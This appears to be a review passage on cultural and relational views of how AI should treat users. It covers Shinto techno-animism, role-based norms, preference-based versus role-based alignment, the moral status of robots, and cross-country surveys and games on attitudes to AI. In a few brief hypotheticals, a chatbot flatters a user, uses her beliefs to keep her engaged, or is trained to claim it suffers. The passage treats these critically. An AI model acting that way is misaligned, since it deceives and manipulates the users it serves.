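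According to Gygi, robots seem most alive when they resist people. He draws on the anthropologist Kubo Akinori, who watched an AIBO at an owners' gathering walk up to a paper screen, look around and push its head through. Sony's developers would have put this down to a sensor, but the owner put it down to the robot's mischievous personality. AIBOs also failed to respond to some people's voices, which looked like dislike. Kubo found that the owners did not think AIBO was alive in the ordinary sense, but they did find it enigmatic.

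This mechanism isn't peculiar to Japan, since drivers elsewhere curse cars that won't start. Gygi's theory explains how a robot comes to seem alive to its owner better than it explains differences between countries. It also leaves culture a role, because the ceremonies he describes are inherited. But the theory does fit the fact that Japanese factories often held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s, then gave them up as robots became common. That fact is awkward for techno-animism, because a deep belief that machines have spirits should not fade as the machines become familiar.

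### Do people in Japan like robots more?

Kureha tests techno-animism against research on how people respond to robots, and begins by distinguishing between seeing a soul in an object and being friendly towards it. Someone who hits a faulty television in anger does so because they treat it as alive. In one study, children abused a robot they regarded as humanlike. Japanese folklore includes tools that acquire spirits after long use and then haunt people.

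The evidence partly supports the claim that beliefs about souls differ between countries. In two surveys that Kureha cites, Japanese students were more likely than students in Britain and Ireland, or in the United States, to say that objects can have souls. Researchers have since measured animism directly in Japan, China and the United States. People everywhere react automatically to some moving objects, even triangles on a screen, as if they were alive, but few would say that a triangle has a mind.

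Friendliness is another matter. The table shows the four main comparisons that Kureha reviews.

| Year | People compared | Attitudes to robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Online respondents in seven countries | Americans were the most positive; Japanese respondents were less positive than expected |
| 2008 | Students in Japan, South Korea and the United States | Koreans and Americans had both good and bad images of robots; Japanese students held neither strongly |
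| 2009 | University staff in Japan and the United States | Japanese staff were more positive in a questionnaire, with little or no difference on a test of automatic associations |
| 2014 | Students in Japan and Europe | Both groups were similarly positive |

In the 2014 study, and in another that compared Japan with Britain, Japanese participants did like human-shaped robots more. But a belief that all artefacts have souls doesn't explain why shape should matter. Kureha suggests that Christianity may make some Europeans uneasy about humanlike machines, which would support part of Yam and colleagues' theory. However, a further study found Americans more comfortable than Japanese people with humanlike robots.

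Kureha also questions whether people in Japan ever had a uniquely harmonious relationship with nature that they could extend to machines. Historians have found that people in Japan cut down vast areas of forest, and that the Tokugawa government and villages later protected forests for practical reasons. Memorial rites for whales expressed fear more than kindness. Many Japanese workers in the 1980s expected to keep their jobs for life, which is another possible explanation for the calm reception of factory robots at the time.

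This evidence is enough to reject techno-animism's strong claim that Shinto makes people in Japan love robots, but it does not show that religion has no influence. Most of the samples were students or people who chose to answer online, and all four comparisons in the table predate today's chatbots. A belief in souls might also affect how people treat a machine they own more than how they rate robots in general. Experiments on cooperation with machines in Japan and the United States test behaviour more directly, but they do not test whether religion causes it.

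### Who benefits from the story?

Gygi and Kureha both think the Shinto explanation persists partly because it is useful. Gygi cites Katsuno's argument that the Japanese state and industry promote humanoid robots as an authentic national tradition to present Japan as the source of future robotics. Sony's executives have also used religious language. When the company brought back its robot dog in 2018, the head of its robotics business suggested that the dog's "essence" lived on cloud servers hosting its "primary deity".

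Foreign writers have their own reasons for repeating the story. Gygi points out that in the 1980s Western commentators compared the Japanese to robots because they supposedly followed rules mechanically. Thirty years later, commentators were praising them as friendly animists. Both descriptions treat 120 million people as if they all thought alike, and make their way of thinking seem exotic. Many people in Japan like the animist description because it is flattering. In Ōi's prayer, for example, a "sensibility particular to Japanese" has the power to save civilisation.

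Robertson helped to popularise the Shinto explanation, but she has also documented some of the drawbacks. The city of Nanto entered Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, in a family register and listed its Japanese developer as its father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades can't have a register of their own unless they become citizens. Robertson also reports that when she asked Japanese roboticists about women's work, they often cut her off by calling it a Western way of thinking.

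Gygi also connects the story with government policy, arguing that care robots were meant to make immigrant nurses unnecessary. His main evidence is a 2012 pledge of 2.39 billion yen, roughly $21 million, for developing such robots. That is very little for replacing a workforce, so the connection is plausible but not well supported. A story can serve someone's interests and still be true, so the research on attitudes is stronger evidence against techno-animism than its usefulness to Sony or the government.

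### Care without personhood

A developer could still learn from these customs without claiming that they explain a nation's attitudes. But they have far less written doctrine behind them than Confucian or Ubuntu thought does. Kami and kuyō have no equivalent of the *Analects* on when to object to a parent, or of Metz's theory of what communal relationships require. Because the customs are about how people should treat things, they also offer little direct guidance on how an AI should treat people.

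These customs are most relevant to how people become attached to objects and part with them. Someone who thanks a worn-out needle isn't confused, and neither is someone who feels grateful to a chatbot. An AI influenced by these customs would not mock that gratitude or keep correcting it. Its developer would give users notice before retiring a model, and perhaps a way to say farewell. A-FUN's memorial services for AIBO robot dogs are a good precedent because they helped owners let go before the company used the parts to repair other AIBOs.

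The same customs show that people can care for an object without thinking it is a person or has rights. Nobody concludes from the needle rite that tailors violated the needles' rights by sewing with them. A-FUN dismantled the AIBOs straight after their funeral. Norimatsu spoke of returning the souls to the owners before the dismantling, so that what remained was a machine. A kami can be evil, so a spirit's presence in a machine would not be a reason to obey the machine or trust its advice.

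The customs also don't make it acceptable for an AI to claim feelings. People thank needles and dolls, which say nothing about themselves. Ōi and Matsunaga could enjoy the puzzle of AIBO because nobody was hiding the machinery from them. A company that trained a companion to insist sincerely that it suffers would end that kind of play. Kureha thinks most adults who treat robots as if they had minds are playing along and aren't deceived, but that children and people with dementia may be.

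Some people like robots because they assume robots have no inner life. Gygi describes a disabled visitor to an event who wept with joy when an android called ASUNA looked at them steadily, because they knew its gaze hid no judgement. A Japanese friend of Gygi's liked small robots that kept falling over on stage more than the human dancers, because the robots had no ego and wanted nothing from him. An AI that claimed a rich inner life would lose this appeal.

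### Little about the job, more about the chatbot

Kami and memorial rites don't settle whether the 24-year-old woman should take the job abroad or how much weight her parents' wishes deserve. A chatbot that brought up Shinto because she wrote from Osaka would be relying on a stereotype. But if she is clearing out her room and can't bring herself to throw away her childhood dolls, the chatbot could find a temple or shrine that accepts them.

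When she says months later that the AI understands her better than her family does, the customs give the AI no reason to treat her attachment as foolish or to encourage it. The Confucian and Ubuntu views are much more useful for deciding whether she should confide in her mother instead.

If she asks the chatbot whether it cares about her and it admits that nobody knows, she might reply that she thinks it has a bit of soul, as Ōi says all things do. The chatbot needn't argue her out of this, since she may mean it as a religious belief, a joke or a way of saying thank you, and it could ask her which. But it shouldn't agree with her just to please her, or use her belief to persuade her to stay.

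## Should an AI follow the norms of the human role it fills?

Confucian and Ubuntu ethics offer much guidance on how an AI should behave, but only to developers and users who accept their ideas about persons. A more general proposal, meant to work without those ideas, is to judge an AI by the relationship it is in, so that an AI tutor should behave as a good human tutor would, and an AI assistant as a good human assistant would.

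*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. If the chatbot's job is to screen people for mental health problems, this reply is a serious failure. If it is a maths tutor, the reply may be a sensible limit. But the example only partly supports the proposal, because a good human tutor would be unlikely to just continue the lesson after hearing this. People in any role are expected to show ordinary decency, even though job descriptions don't mention it.

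### Four functions of a relationship

Earp and other psychologists first developed the relational norms model for relationships between people. It describes four functions that a relationship can serve:

- **Care** is help given in response to need, without expecting anything in return.
- **Transaction** is an exchange of benefits in which people keep track of who owes what.
- **Hierarchy** coordinates people who have unequal authority, ideally to the benefit of both.
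- **Mating** covers sexual and romantic bonds.

Each role combines these functions differently, and a norm can forbid a function as well as require it. Parents owe young children care and have authority over them, and most societies strongly forbid mating between parent and child. Friends owe each other care and usually don't track who owes what. A boss has authority over an employee and pays for the employee's work. People therefore judge the same conduct differently depending on the role. They condemn a parent who doesn't feed a hungry child much more harshly than a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay. In American samples, these norms predicted moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

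Earp and colleagues think all societies need the four functions because all face the problems these functions solve. But societies differ in which relationships should serve a function and in what counts as serving it. Neighbours in a Chinese farming village may look after one another without counting favours, while neighbours in a city apartment block may owe each other very little. Norms also change over time, as when doctors began to involve patients in decisions they had once made for them.

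The model describes only what people expect of one another, not whether those expectations are justified. If a society expects wives to obey their husbands, the model includes that expectation, and an AI that took its duties straight from the model would repeat it. Confucian role ethics makes the stronger claim that roles really do create duties.

### Which norms carry over to an AI?

Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems feel nothing and have no welfare. If so, care between a user and an AI can't be mutual, because the AI has no needs for the user to meet. A friend also helps for the user's sake, whereas an AI's help depends on its programming and often on a subscription. Users may be hurt if designers keep reminding them that their AI friend doesn't really care, but without those reminders they may trust the AI too much and tell it things they would otherwise keep private.

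An AI can also provide some aspects of care better than people can. It doesn't get tired or impatient, and someone who is ashamed of a problem may find it easier to talk to an AI than to a person. Earp and colleagues worry that users will then come to expect the same of their friends, who have limited time and energy.

Transaction norms apply mostly to the company behind the AI. The AI needs no favours, but it can act as if it did. A user who feels she ought to return its kindness may give it time, money or personal data that benefit the company, and she may never find out how much her data is worth.

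Norms of hierarchy are harder to apply to an AI. A good subordinate follows reasonable orders, refuses immoral ones and takes responsibility for refusing. Developers can train an AI to refuse, but few people think it can bear responsibility. The same doubt applies when the AI is in charge. Pupils may feel obliged to obey an AI teacher that explains things well, notices when they are confused and tells them to hand in their homework. But if real authority requires moral responsibility, the AI has no real authority of its own. Earp and colleagues leave open whether an AI can have such authority. They think people may refuse to hand important decisions over to an AI completely, but may also start deferring to systems that keep proving competent.

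An AI can flirt or play a romantic partner even if, as assumed here, it can't desire anyone or be hurt by rejection. This may help a shy user practise, but it may also make human partners seem like hard work, because the AI never has a bad day or wants something the user doesn't.

Most relationships with an AI include a third party, the company that provides it. Earp and colleagues compare the company to parents who hire a nanny. The nanny cares for the child within limits the parents set, and if they have to let her go, they will try to prepare the child because they love the child. A company controls its AI at least as closely, but has no such concern for the user unless it is profitable. When an update stopped the companion app Replika from returning sexual advances, some users said the change had done them real harm.

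Some norms protect only the person in a role, who also has a life outside it. A nanny gets holidays, a tutor isn't phoned at midnight, and an army commander can't tell a soldier how to spend her evenings off. These norms lose their purpose when an AI fills the role, because it has no life outside the role to protect. Norms that protect the other party still apply. A therapist must not exploit a client's trust, and this matters just as much when the therapist is a machine. Other limits protect both sides when a human fills the role. A therapist's hour ends, and a tired friend eventually suggests going to bed, so the other person returns to the rest of her life. Developers who want an AI to fill such roles may have to add limits to replace those that came from human tiredness.

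Role norms are also hard to apply when one chatbot can be a tutor, a fitness coach and a confidant in the same afternoon. Earp and colleagues suggest giving an AI one main role and a few limited secondary ones, so that a tutor could offer some emotional support without becoming a friend. This approach suits a tutoring app much better than a general assistant.

### What people expect of an AI in a role

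In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues tested the model with 432 American adults. Participants imagined a world ten years in the future and considered seven relationships, including teacher and student, close friends, and long-term romantic partners. Some participants read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. They then rated how far each party should behave in line with the four functions.

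Participants often resisted applying norms of care and mating to an AI, even when it was a friend or a romantic partner. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship. For example, they thought a human student should be the equal of an AI teacher. But they still applied some norms to AI, and found romance between teacher and student about as unacceptable with an AI teacher as with a human one.

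These answers are evidence against copying human norms wholesale. But they are reactions to an imagined superintelligence, and people who already talk to an AI companion every day might answer differently.

Reinecke and colleagues surveyed only Americans, and the closest international studies measure something else. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) examined willingness to use AI in four roles, using a 2023 survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. On average, 76% would use an AI companion, 61% would discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, 50% would let an AI teach their child and 45% would let an AI diagnose them. The share who would let an AI teach their child ranged from 25% to 77% between countries. Across the four roles, a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the most and least willing countries remained after the researchers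 adjusted for gender, trust in online information, loneliness and other individual differences.

People's willingness to use an AI in a role does not show how they think it should behave in that role. A father might let an AI teach his daughter and still expect it to defer to him. The question about companions also covered support with "day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like an assistant's role than a friend's.

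*Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on another analysis of the same survey, which grouped the countries into nine cultural clusters. Respondents in the Arab-Islamic, Confucian Asian, sub-Saharan African and South Asian clusters were readier to give AI these roles than those in English-speaking Western countries, and Nordic and Germanic respondents were the least ready. For the companion role, the figures were 62.5% in the sub-Saharan cluster and 32.9% in the Nordic one. Yet the lowest figure for any country in Yankouskaya and colleagues' paper was 50.8%. The two analyses probably counted the answers differently, so the order of the regions is more reliable than the percentages. The nine-cluster analysis also could not establish that the questions meant the same thing in every culture.

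*CompanionSim* (2026) comes closer to measuring judgments of behaviour. It found no significant differences between four countries in how people reacted when an AI behaved like a companion, although Nigerian participants gave higher ratings overall. People in different countries may therefore differ more in how warmly they regard AI than in which behaviour they welcome from it, though one null result can't establish this.

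### Role standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should align AI with standards for the role it fills, instead of the usual target, a user's preferences. Preferences change over time and depend on the situation, and people can't always rank their options. People also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings and come to want what those surroundings offer. An AI that aims to satisfy a user's preferences has no way to decide between what she wants now and what she will want in a year, and the easiest way to satisfy her may be to change what she wants.

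A standard of good assistance can cover these situations. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and stays neutral about which is best. It recognises that her values can matter more than a passing request, and lets them develop without manipulating her. It may try to dissuade an angry person from hurting someone else, and may refuse to harm anyone directly.

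Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think common training methods already align chatbots somewhat with the norms of an assistant's role. People who compare a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it. This weakens Schmer-Galunder's complaint that developers reduce values to preferences, because the scores partly reflect judgments about what makes a good assistant.

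When an AI serves many people, the traditional answer is to add up their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi gave this answer a mathematical basis in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the AI's too, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, so does the AI. Then the value the AI assigns to an outcome *x* must be a weighted sum of the values that the *n* people assign to it:

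U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Each U on the right is one person's valuation, and each w is the weight that person receives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumptions because people often can't put their own values on a single scale, and comparing one person's scale with another's is even harder. They also doubt that any company or government would build an AI that served all of humanity impartially. They propose instead that the people affected by each kind of AI negotiate standards for it, so that self-driving cars and personal assistants follow different rules.

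### Who sets the standards?

The main objection is that societies disagree about what a role requires. Some may expect a young woman's adviser to keep her plans secret from her parents, while others may expect the adviser to involve them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI could follow the norms people would agree to if they bargained, even if no bargaining takes place. They add that groups don't need to agree where an AI hardly affects outsiders, because each group can run its own AI. They also think people will find it easier to agree on norms than on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

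This reply works well for a tutoring app, since schools in Seoul and Lagos can set different standards without harming each other. It works less well for the 24-year-old woman with the job offer abroad. Her decision affects her parents, and whether they count as outsiders to it or parties to it depends on which concept of the person is applied. An imagined bargain has the same problem, because its result depends on who takes part and what they may reasonably refuse.

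The sketch of a good assistant also favours one side. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the sketch's limits on harming others might be seen as Mill's harm principle applied to AI. Its neutrality about hard choices goes further than Mill, who wanted people to tell each other when they were making a mistake. A Confucian minister who stayed neutral while his ruler blundered would be failing at his job. This is more a problem for the sketch than for the method, since they offer the sketch as a suggestion and want society to decide.

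Some roles have no settled standards. According to *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), people with AI companions were unsure whether loyalty and exclusivity applied to these relationships, and wondered whether it was ethical to have both a human partner and an AI partner. Until people work out such norms, a company can define "companion" to suit itself. JeeLoo Liu's principles for Confucian robots have the same problem. Role-based alignment therefore needs some limits that don't come from the role, such as a ban on exploiting the user's trust.

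### Does moral status come from relationships?

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel make the more radical claim that a being's moral status arises from how people encounter it and live with it. Most theories instead base moral status on something about the being itself, such as its ability to suffer. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's face makes a demand on us before we know anything about what lies behind it. On this view, if a family talks to its robot and would mourn it, the robot's moral status comes from that relationship and didn't exist before it.

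People can judge an AI by its role without accepting this view. Earp and his many co-authors, including Coeckelbergh, assume that current AI is not sentient and still ask how it should treat its users. Coeckelbergh's view also differs from Metz's, in which status depends on a *capacity* for relationships, so the robot Adam might keep its status even if everyone disliked it.

Critics object that the theory makes moral status depend on human attitudes. Slave owners failed to relate to enslaved people as equals, but that did not lower enslaved people's moral status. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat something as having moral status it lacks. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that AI built for social interaction makes this mistake more likely, because its designers give it traits that prompt moral responses in people. It concludes that we need some further basis for deciding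 which relationships really confer moral status.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reply that looking for inner properties is no safer. Nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, philosophers can't agree on what consciousness is, and powerful people have often denied others moral status by claiming that those others lacked reason. Gunkel accepts a kind of relativism, but one in which people still have to set standards together and keep revising them.

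Inner properties can matter even if, as the reply shows, they are hard to detect. If a robot could feel pain, burning it would be wrong even if its owner felt nothing for it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel describe well how people come to treat something as mattering, but they are less convincing about what does matter, because their theory would make it hard for a community that had been cruel to a being to see what it had done wrong.

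Other relational thinkers want attention to stay on humans. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) proposes a relational ethics for systems that sort people and predict their behaviour. She starts from the position of the people these systems harm most, puts understanding people ahead of predicting them, and treats machine learning as something that changes society as well as measuring it. She and Jelle van Dijk also argue that human welfare should take priority over debates about robot rights.

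Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, draws on feminist and Ubuntu philosophy to argue that the right decision depends on the situation in which someone makes it. She regards AI as an artefact within a network of people and institutions, and holds the people responsible for what it does. Birhane and Dignum give little guidance on how a chatbot should respond to a lonely user, but their approach exposes a gap in the role-based one. The role-based approach starts from the role an AI already fills, so it can easily overlook who put the AI there and who benefits.

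### The job offer and the five views compared

A role-based chatbot would need to know what the 24-year-old woman is using it for. A careers adviser could focus on the pay, the visa and her prospects. A general assistant that followed Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sketch would also help her understand what the move would mean for her parents, then leave the choice to her without making a recommendation.

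When she says months later that the chatbot understands her better than her family does, its role has shifted from adviser to confidant, though nobody decided it should. Earp and colleagues want an AI to restate its role and limits when a user goes beyond them, so the chatbot should kindly tell her what it can and can't be to her. If she asks whether it cares about her, it could explain that its help doesn't come from the kind of concern a friend would have.

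Earp and colleagues cover Confucian, Ubuntu and Japanese ideas in one footnote. They suggest that a Confucian might be cautious about entering relationships with AI at all. They also cite funerals for robots as a sign of Japanese techno-animism, which Gygi and Kureha give good reasons to doubt.

In the table, "stated" means the source makes the point about AI or robots. "Inferred" means the point comes from a source or custom about people or things, and the entry extends it to AI.

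| View | Deference | Intimacy | Self-presentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individualist | Inferred from Mill: warn and advise, then leave the user's own affairs to her | Inferred from Mill: accept attachments she chooses, but don't cultivate them for profit | Inferred from Kant and Mill: don't deceive her; keep to fiction she has agreed to |
| Confucian | Stated by Zhu and colleagues: rebuke a user who is about to do wrong | Stated by Bell and Wang: help people care for their families, and don't take their place | Inferred from the *Analects*: don't claim the name of friend or relative |
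| Ubuntu | Inferred from Gyekye and Metz: consider everyone affected, without simply siding with the majority | Inferred from Metz: strengthen the user's ties to other people | Inferred from Metz and Menkiti: don't claim sympathy or a place in the family |
| Shinto-influenced | Inferred from beliefs about kami: a spirit in a machine is no reason to obey it | Inferred from memorial rites: respect attachment and allow a farewell | Inferred from memorial rites: claim no feelings, and don't argue users out of their beliefs |
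| Role-based | Stated by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues: inform hard choices, stay neutral, refuse to harm others | Stated by Earp and colleagues: stay as close as the role requires; a tutor shouldn't become a friend | Stated by Earp and colleagues: be open about the role and its limits, and repeat them when needed |

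## Do people in different cultures want different amounts of control over AI?

The norms in the table above come from philosophers, customs and a theory of roles, and the people who use AI may want something else. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people to describe their ideal AI. The team included Hazel Markus, who helped introduce the idea of independent and interdependent selves in 1991. The team expected people with an independent self to want control over AI, and people with an interdependent self to want connection with it and be readier to let it play an active part in their lives.

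### Control, connection and "capacities to influence"

The main survey covered 127 European Americans and 105 African Americans, recruited through the online platform CloudResearch, and 116 Chinese people in Beijing, recruited through a Chinese platform. Each participant read about one of six imagined future AIs, each with a different job: managing a home, looking after people's well-being, helping a team, teaching, protecting wildlife or checking a factory line for errors. On a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important"), they then rated how important it is for people to control what the AI does and to have a sense of connection with it.

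Participants also chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with feelings and an AI without them. Ge and colleagues scored the more active or humanlike option as 2 and the other as 1. They used the average to measure what they called a preference for "capacities to influence".

| Measure | Scale | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation associated with group |
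| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of control over the AI | 1–5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection with the AI | 1–5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preferred capacities to influence | 1–2 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

All the differences between pairs of groups were statistically significant except the one between European and African Americans on control. They remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

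The groups differed least on control. Chinese respondents still rated it well above the middle of the scale and about as highly as connection, which suggests they wanted both. European Americans rated control 1.6 points higher than connection.

The phrase "capacities to influence" is also misleading, because none of the choices given to respondents concerned whether an AI should try to change a user's mind. Among Chinese respondents, 82% chose an AI with feelings, compared with 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans. For an AI with autonomy, the figures were 76%, 48% and 28%. Other choices concerned whether the AI has a body or needs care from people.

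Many people don't want an AI to try to influence them in that way. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 English-speaking online workers had written for an ideal AI. About 18% rejected an AI that was biased or tried to sway them, making this the least popular trait. Many of them said they wanted to make their own decisions. A person could easily want an AI with feelings and still object if it tried to sway her decision about a job.

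The choice closest to deference was whether an AI should deal with people on their terms or its own. Among Chinese respondents, 52% chose the AI's own terms, compared with 20% in each American group. Even this result doesn't show when a chatbot should overrule or contradict a user, because respondents were imagining future AI as a whole and the question did not mention disagreement.

Ge and colleagues suggest experimenting with AIs that have "needs", to make relationships between people and AI more mutual. Their results give this some support, since 59% of Chinese respondents preferred an AI that also needs care from people. But wanting a future AI to have needs is different from wanting a current one to pretend to have them.

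### Differences within the United States

African Americans valued connection more than European Americans did, by 0.53 points, a difference that a developer would miss by treating Americans as having one set of preferences. The two groups lived in the same country, answered in the same language and came from the same platform, so translation can't explain the difference, and national policy can't easily explain it either. It was more than two-fifths as large as the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents.

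Ge and colleagues argue that African Americans draw on both independent and interdependent ideas of the self, and had predicted that African Americans' answers would fall between those of the other two groups. The answers did so for connection and for the nine choices, but on control they were close to those of European Americans. The explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because a group that holds both ideas could resemble either of the others on any question. Religion, income, or experience of discrimination could also produce differences between Americans, and of these the survey adjusted only for income.

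Averages also hide disagreement within each group. African Americans were almost evenly split on whether an AI should have feelings. An AI that inferred preferences from nationality would misjudge 18% of the Chinese respondents on that question and 41% on whether an AI should need care.

### Did the survey measure the self?

Ge and colleagues measured people's ideas about the self only in a separate pilot survey of 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Participants chose which of seven pictures matched their ideal. Each picture showed a person and an environment joined by two arrows, one in each direction, whose relative sizes showed how much each influenced the other. The pictures ranged from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). "Environment" included other people, objects and social norms.

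European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The two American groups did not differ significantly, and group membership accounted for about 7% of the variation. In the main survey, the researchers inferred respondents' view of the self from their group.

This leaves the causal claim largely untested. Chinese respondents may want connection with AI because they have interdependent selves, or for some other reason that also distinguishes them from Americans. The two American groups add to the doubt, because they differed clearly in their wishes for AI but not in their pictures of the self. That is only weak evidence against the theory, since the pilot could have missed a modest difference. The picture scale would also make it hard to identify someone who holds both ideas, because a person who wants strong influence in both directions would choose the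 middle picture, and so would a person who wants very little in either.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one difference might help explain another. The importance people gave to control and connection accounted for part of the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents on the nine choices. But this analysis relates some preferences about AI to others and leaves out how people see themselves. A proper test would measure self-concept and AI preferences in the same people, and see whether the more interdependent people within each group want less control. This is worth checking because in Vignoles and colleagues' survey of 55 groups, patterns between groups often disappeared among individuals.

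In their research review *AI and Culture*, Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela (2024) argue that individualists may be more likely to see AI as separate from themselves and as a threat to their uniqueness and autonomy. An individualist who takes pride in his baking, for instance, would distrust a bread machine. Collectivists are more likely to treat AI as an extension of themselves and are more comfortable with companies collecting their data, according to *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, a summary from Esade, Valenzuela's business school.

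The review treats national differences in AI adoption as a sign that culture matters. Esade reports that 50–59% of companies in India, Singapore and China have adopted AI, compared with 26–33% in France, Spain and the United States. These figures are weak evidence about how people understand the self, because a company's decision to adopt AI also depends on wages, regulation and what it makes. The summary uses Korea and India as examples of collectivism, but Kitayama and colleagues now think East Asians and South Asians are interdependent in quite different ways.

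### How people treat a cooperative AI

Surveys record what people say they want, but their behaviour may differ. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, paid people to play games with a human or an AI. They recruited 600 people in Japan through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from their earlier experiment. Each person played one game, once, and knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

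In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points for each player and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect while the other cooperates. The table shows how many people cooperated.

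| Decision | Japan: human partner | Japan: AI partner | US: human partner | US: AI partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player's decision in the Trust game is the most revealing, because that player already knows that the partner has cooperated. In the United States, 66% of second players exploited a trusting AI, but only 25% exploited a trusting human. In Japan, the figures were 44% and 34%, a significantly smaller gap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap was also smaller in Japan among people who expected their partner to cooperate, but the difference between the countries was not significant.

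Afterwards, players rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5), while players in Japan felt similarly guilty about exploiting either. Guilt may have restrained the Japanese players, but Karpus and colleagues note that they found only a correlation.

The experiment improves on a survey because fairness cost people money. A second player in Japan who cooperated gave up ¥60, roughly 55 cents. The results support a difference between the countries better than they support the claim that people in Japan never exploit AI more than humans. In the Trust game, fewer people in Japan cooperated with the AI than with humans, and the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one they saw across both games.

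Exploiting an AI is also different from wanting control over it, since someone can treat an AI fairly and still want to be able to switch it off. Karpus and colleagues also didn't measure anyone's view of the self, and they used "culture" to mean only country of residence. People in Japan may care more about their reputation even in front of a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a human who benefits from the AI's winnings, though no human did in the experiment. The researchers tentatively infer that automated taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York, but this is risky because a taxi usually has a passenger who could benefit.

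The results don't fully extend to the rest of East Asia either. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than ones with human drivers. The gap also varies between experiments. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), 52% of participants cooperated with humans and 49% with AI, which was not a significant difference.

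### Wider surveys from 2025 and 2026

Repeating Ge and colleagues' survey in Africa, South Asia and Latin America would show whether the pattern holds beyond China and the United States. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI. They found few regional differences, and those they highlight concern qualities such as caution and truthfulness, not influence. Their sample included only one African country and two South American ones. The large recent surveys cover many more countries but use different questions.

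*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most respondents in every country wanted AI regulated. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa. China's high support complicates the idea that Chinese people care less about controlling AI. They may want less control in their own dealings with it but expect the state to regulate it.

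Respondents also chose between hypothetical regulations that differed in their aims and in who was in charge. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government control to self-regulation by companies. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is less equipped to govern a complex technology. This explanation is based on institutions rather than concepts of the self.

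*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) has the widest coverage. It uses the latest World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of social, moral and political attitudes. Its sample is 40,960 respondents from 24 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Peru and Bolivia. Of those who gave a view on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% said good.

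Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. Approval of AI ranged from 49% among one group of religious traditionalists to 62% among secular people who favour private choice, but other religious groups were nearly as favourable as the secular group. Differences between the eleven groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individual answers. Optimism about science and technology in general predicted those answers much better. This suggests that someone's broad outlook on life is a poor guide to what they think of AI, though none of these results measure how much control people want over it.

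In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States and China read about a shopping AI, varying how independently it could act. In both countries, people who read about a more autonomous AI believed more strongly in conspiracy theories about AI, for example that it gathers information in order to control humanity. Chinese respondents may therefore like autonomy in an ideal AI but still worry about it in one that handles their shopping.

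### The limits of cross-cultural surveys

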